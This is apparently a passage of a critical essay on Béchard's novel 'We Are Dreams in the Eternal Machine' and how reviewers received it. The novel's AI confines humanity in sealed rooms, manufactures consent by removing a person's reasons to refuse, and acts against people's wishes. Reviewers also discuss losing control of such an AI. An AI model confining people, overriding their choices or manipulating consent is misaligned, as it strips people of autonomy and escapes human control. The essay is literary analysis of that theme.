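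This suggests that much of what people value about reality is the people they know in it. It also shows how the machine could have obtained something like consent, by taking everyone else first and then asking Ava. She might well have said yes, but only because it had already removed her best reason for saying no. Weijers's participants could at least have stayed in a world with strangers, where they might have made new friends.

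In the first of these surveys, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept, as were people interested in virtual reality. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so the pattern may be due to chance, but it fits Béchard's suggestion that people unhappy with this world would sign up first.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that psychological biases may explain why people refuse the machine. He points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. Their experience is good evidence that a simulated life can be worthwhile, but much weaker evidence that it can be when lived alone, because people go to Second Life largely to meet other users.

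### The return of death

The machine's arrangement breaks down when something threatens the universe. In his reader's review *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine* (2026), Andrew Oliver describes an ending in which the machine asks for help from the people it has trapped. Béchard told Zafar-Arif that the ending came to him as he wrote. He reasoned that since human thinking confined the machine, there had to be something smarter elsewhere in the universe, and he decided to "reintroduce death" to see how it would change people who had lived without it. He thought the idea of death was so deeply programmed into us that it would instantly regain its power, even after thousands of years.

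This reverses much of what the machine has done. It had left people unable to harm or even affect one another, and none of them was essential. Now it needs them, and they may be able to help save everyone. Michael gets something like the struggle he wanted. Death also gives people a way out of the machine, though most of them wouldn't have asked for that one.

Ludwick concludes that the characters discover a paradox of human existence: "a meaningful life cannot be an infinite one". Ava's early story gives this some support, but her later life counts heavily against it. In the opening chapter, she has heard that mortality drives people to create, but she "could imagine life just fine without it". After the machine makes her young, she paints only a few halfhearted self-portraits over several years and sleeps for months at a time. She then goes on, however, to make art for centuries.

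Of the other characters, Michael wants a future, Jonah wants revenge, and Simon wants forgiveness. They aren't really complaining about the length of their lives. If Simon became mortal but stayed alone in his room, he would still have nobody to ask, and less time to find someone. Béchard also claims less than Ludwick does. He says death has power over people, which it could have without improving their lives.

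The ending can't show whether a life needs death to be meaningful, because death returns along with danger, a common purpose and a chance to matter to other people, and any of these might make a life more meaningful. A fair test would need people who had company and could leave whenever they liked, and whose lives still became empty because they never ended, but the machine never let anyone live like that.

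## How the novel was reviewed

Trade and literary magazines mostly liked the novel, while general readers were more divided. Publishers Weekly called it "deeply thoughtful" in October 2024, and Michelle Anne Schingler called it "extraordinary" in a starred review in Foreword Reviews. Zoe McKenna, in the British Columbia Review in April 2025, and The Miramichi Reader, in May 2025, also reviewed it warmly. Milkweed Editions quotes the Toronto Star as calling it a "poetic and profound meditation". Tong Zhou, in Harvard Review in April 2026, was the most reserved of the magazine critics. Zhou admired the book's ambition but thought the ambition sometimes got in the way.

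On Goodreads, a website where readers rate books, the novel had 221 ratings on 17 May 2026: 56 five-star, 76 four-star, 53 three-star, 24 two-star and 12 one-star. The mean is about 3.6. These people chose to read and rate the book, so they don't represent readers in general. Their written reviews vary widely. In July 2025, Corey thought it might be the best fiction of the year, while in December 2025, Foster Moss regretted having finished it.

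The magazines also choose which books to review, which probably makes the novel's reception look more favourable. Foreword Reviews says it recommends only books it loves. The Miramichi Reader's reviewer, an author herself, says she reviews books partly to support other authors.

Some of the novel's honours are weaker than they sound. Literary Hub's *100 notable small press books of 2025* includes it on the recommendation of the novelist Rebecca Hirsch Garcia. Forty reviewers read hundreds of books for that list, which, according to its introduction, is neither a best-of list nor a juried selection. The novel's publisher, Milkweed Editions, nevertheless credits her praise to "Best Books from Indie Presses". Milkweed also quotes The Millions' *Most Anticipated* (2025), a preview of nearly 100 forthcoming books, only some of which the contributors had read. In Reactor's *Can't Miss Indie Press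 Speculative Fiction for January and February 2025* (2025), Tobias Carroll offers little judgement of his own and quotes a line from Court Ludwick's review in Necessary Fiction, which had appeared by 24 January 2025. Milkweed quotes the same line. The novel appears not to have won any prizes, been translated or been discussed by AI researchers.

### What critics thought it said about AI

Most critics don't treat the machine as a villain, but they disagree about what, if anything, the book warns against.

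Publishers Weekly called the novel a "convincing counterpoint" to science fiction's "often naive or romanticized" stories of uploaded minds. Béchard's characters don't seem to be uploads, since the machine restores their bodies and keeps them in rooms. But the comparison works because they keep the troubles that people in romantic upload stories are supposed to leave behind with their bodies. Schingler quotes a fitting line from the novel about a "perfect future that is somehow brilliantly continuous with the awful past".

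Publishers Weekly also thought Béchard's background in journalism showed in his writing about state surveillance. The machine fits that theme as well as the Confederacy does, because it must watch people more closely than any government could to learn what everyone wants.

McKenna read the book as a cautionary tale that "in many ways" comes too late, because AI is already part of online shopping, farming, home appliances and vehicles. These examples show that people depend on AI, but a farmer can depend on software and still decide how he lives. The novel's machine is frightening because nobody can refuse it, and McKenna's examples are poor evidence that people have already lost that choice.

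She is more convincing on the politics. Less than three months after the book came out, she thought the divisions that cause the novel's civil war had already grown starker. Alexander Sallas's review in the Literary Review of Canada in May 2025 also begins with the fall of the United States rather than the machine. Both reviewers were writing for Canadian magazines, and the collapse of a neighbouring country may have seemed at least as urgent as the AI.

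Béchard said he didn't want to write a book with a moral about AI, though a novel can serve as a warning even if its author didn't intend one. But McKenna herself writes that the characters feel excitement and relief at being in the machine's care, as well as fear and loss, and the relief would fit less well in a plain warning.

Zhou thought the book was mainly about people, with the machine as a mirror showing that human desire is insatiable and that people never see reality clearly. Zhou ends by asking whether we are any freer than the people inside the machine. But much of this reading comes from the machine's own theory of why people are unhappy, and the machine has to justify confining them. The theory also fits some characters badly, because Simon's wish for forgiveness and Jonah's for revenge could be satisfied, but not with copies.

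Ludwick blames what people pass on to the things they make. She sees the machine as stuck in a human-centred way of existing, destroying in order to create, and asks how we can stop our creations from "replicating the worst parts of ourselves". She makes a similar point about Jae, who has the same flaws as everyone else even though her designers edited her DNA to produce the best of humanity.

The machine's rule and its need for energy are enough to explain its expansion, without any inherited greed. But people wrote that rule, and it was very human of them to leave out everything except themselves. Ludwick's reading therefore holds despite the objection, and it explains more of the book than the others do because it covers both the AI and the engineered child. It is also more hopeful than Zhou's, because if the trouble is what the makers put into the machine, they could have done better.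 Improving the machine would not help much if the trouble were insatiable desire.

The Millions called the machine "rogue but benevolent", and Hirsch Garcia, for Literary Hub, called it "benevolent, yet indifferent". Garcia's description is better, because the machine works for people's good and apparently feels nothing for them. But Lisa Fox, an author who reviewed the book on Goodreads in December 2025, described an AI that becomes sentient and called this her "worst nightmare".

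Several reviewers found the story plausible. Hirsch Garcia called it "all too plausible", and The Miramichi Reader found the plot "both terrifying and plausible" given how fast technology is advancing. Publishers Weekly thought Béchard had worked out the implications of his premise rigorously. None of them examines the machine's reasoning, so it's unclear whether they believed that a rule against harm would lead to seven billion sealed rooms or just that someone might build a very powerful AI and lose control of it. A Goodreads reader called Rose gave up in April 2025, almost 100 pages in, because she could not believe the premise was possible.

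### Structure and characters

McKenna admitted that the novel's overlapping memories can be overwhelming at first, and compared the confusion to waking in a blue room. But she found it "deeply satisfying" to unwrap the story piece by piece. Ludwick liked the contrast between the characters' isolation and their crossing storylines, which let a reader follow connections between people who will never meet again.

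Zhou thought that the many backstories and perspectives occasionally muddied the world-building, but also gave the book some of its intellectual weight. Other readers lost patience before they saw how the stories fit together. Anneka Shepherd wrote in June 2025 that she needed at least 100 pages to work out what was going on and another 100 to realize that she wasn't excited about reading it.

The most detailed attack is a September 2025 Goodreads review by calmaester, who disliked nearly everything except the premise. Calmaester's best point concerns a conversation between Lux and Michael. Michael remembers it, and Jonah later watches it play out, but the second telling adds nothing about what either man thinks or feels. Repeating the scene would be worthwhile only if it looked different to Jonah.

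Calmaester also complained that all the characters sound the same. This is hard to put down to general irritation, because Lisa Fox, who gave the book four stars and finished it in two days, made nearly the same complaint and exempted only Lux. Ludwick valued Michael for raising questions about progress, Ava for the desire to create, and Simon for showing how poverty and family history shape a life. Her praise doesn't really answer the complaint, since characters can stand for different things and still talk alike.

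Reviewers disagreed about how appealing the characters are. The Miramichi Reader found them relatable. McKenna thought perhaps none of them was very likeable, but that each gave a genuine view of life under the machine. Demi Farantos, writing in July 2025, enjoyed much of the book but felt that it lacked humanity for a story about what makes us human, and that Jae's engineered origins made no difference to the plot.

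Foster Moss objected more specifically to the novel's non-binary character, who isn't really human. Moss thought the character was meant to "expand trans horizons" but ended up suggesting that trans people are less than human. Béchard may have intended a compliment, since Lux hopes everyone will outgrow being human, but a reader might understandably not take it as one. McKenna, Ludwick and Zhou don't discuss it.

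### The prose

Critics had few complaints about the writing. McKenna called it elegant, The Miramichi Reader called it dreamlike, and Hirsch Garcia, less enthusiastically, called it "solid". Calmaester likes lyrical prose but felt nothing for these characters, because the book describes their emotions from a distance and covers eons in a sentence.

Béchard's note at the end of the book says that he used AI for research. After reading it, calmaester wrote that the characters "read like people written by AI", while declining to accuse him of using it for more than research. There is no evidence that he did, and most of the book predates GPT-4. Calmaester's own diagnosis, too much distance from the characters, is a fault that novelists managed without any help from computers. But the note gave a bored reader a ready explanation for being bored, and other authors who disclose their use of AI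 can probably expect the same. (Another Goodreads reader, Liza_lo, passed on the information "for the anti-AI crowd" in September 2025 and still found the book thoughtful.)

### Length and the ending

Andrew Oliver reviewed the novel on his website in February 2026 and did not recommend it, concluding that it was "too much work for the payoff". He liked the extreme timescale and seeing what the end of the universe would look like to a large civilization. But he struggled to finish the book and found the buildup long and the resolution unsatisfying.

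Calmaester wanted a novella about two people and the machine. Béchard's short first draft may have been closer to that book.

Readers objected to different parts of the novel. In July 2025, Vsevolod Vodonenko found the "teenager drama" boring and the sex off-putting, and wanted more about how the AI came to exist. More of the complaints are about life inside the machine. Aaron Vanderlip, who enjoyed the novel, wrote in May 2025 that it rambled once the characters got there, and another reader found the part called "Eternity" repetitive. Even calmaester acknowledged that things happen to Jae and Simon in the Confederacy.

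The premise partly explains this. A machine that prevents all harm and grants every wish removes most of what plots are made of, while the Confederacy has plenty of it because people there can get hurt. But the premise isn't the whole explanation, because Ava's opening chapter also takes place inside the machine and builds a good deal of suspense around one missing painting.

Reviewers disagreed about the ending. Hirsch Garcia thought each of the book's revelations felt "earned and necessary". Zhou found some plot points implausible, particularly towards the end, and blamed the emphasis on philosophical reflection. Lisa Fox found the ending satisfying but a little rushed after such a long and complex story. Sian, writing on Goodreads in May 2026, wrote that the story "doesn't finish with a bang" but thought this suited it.
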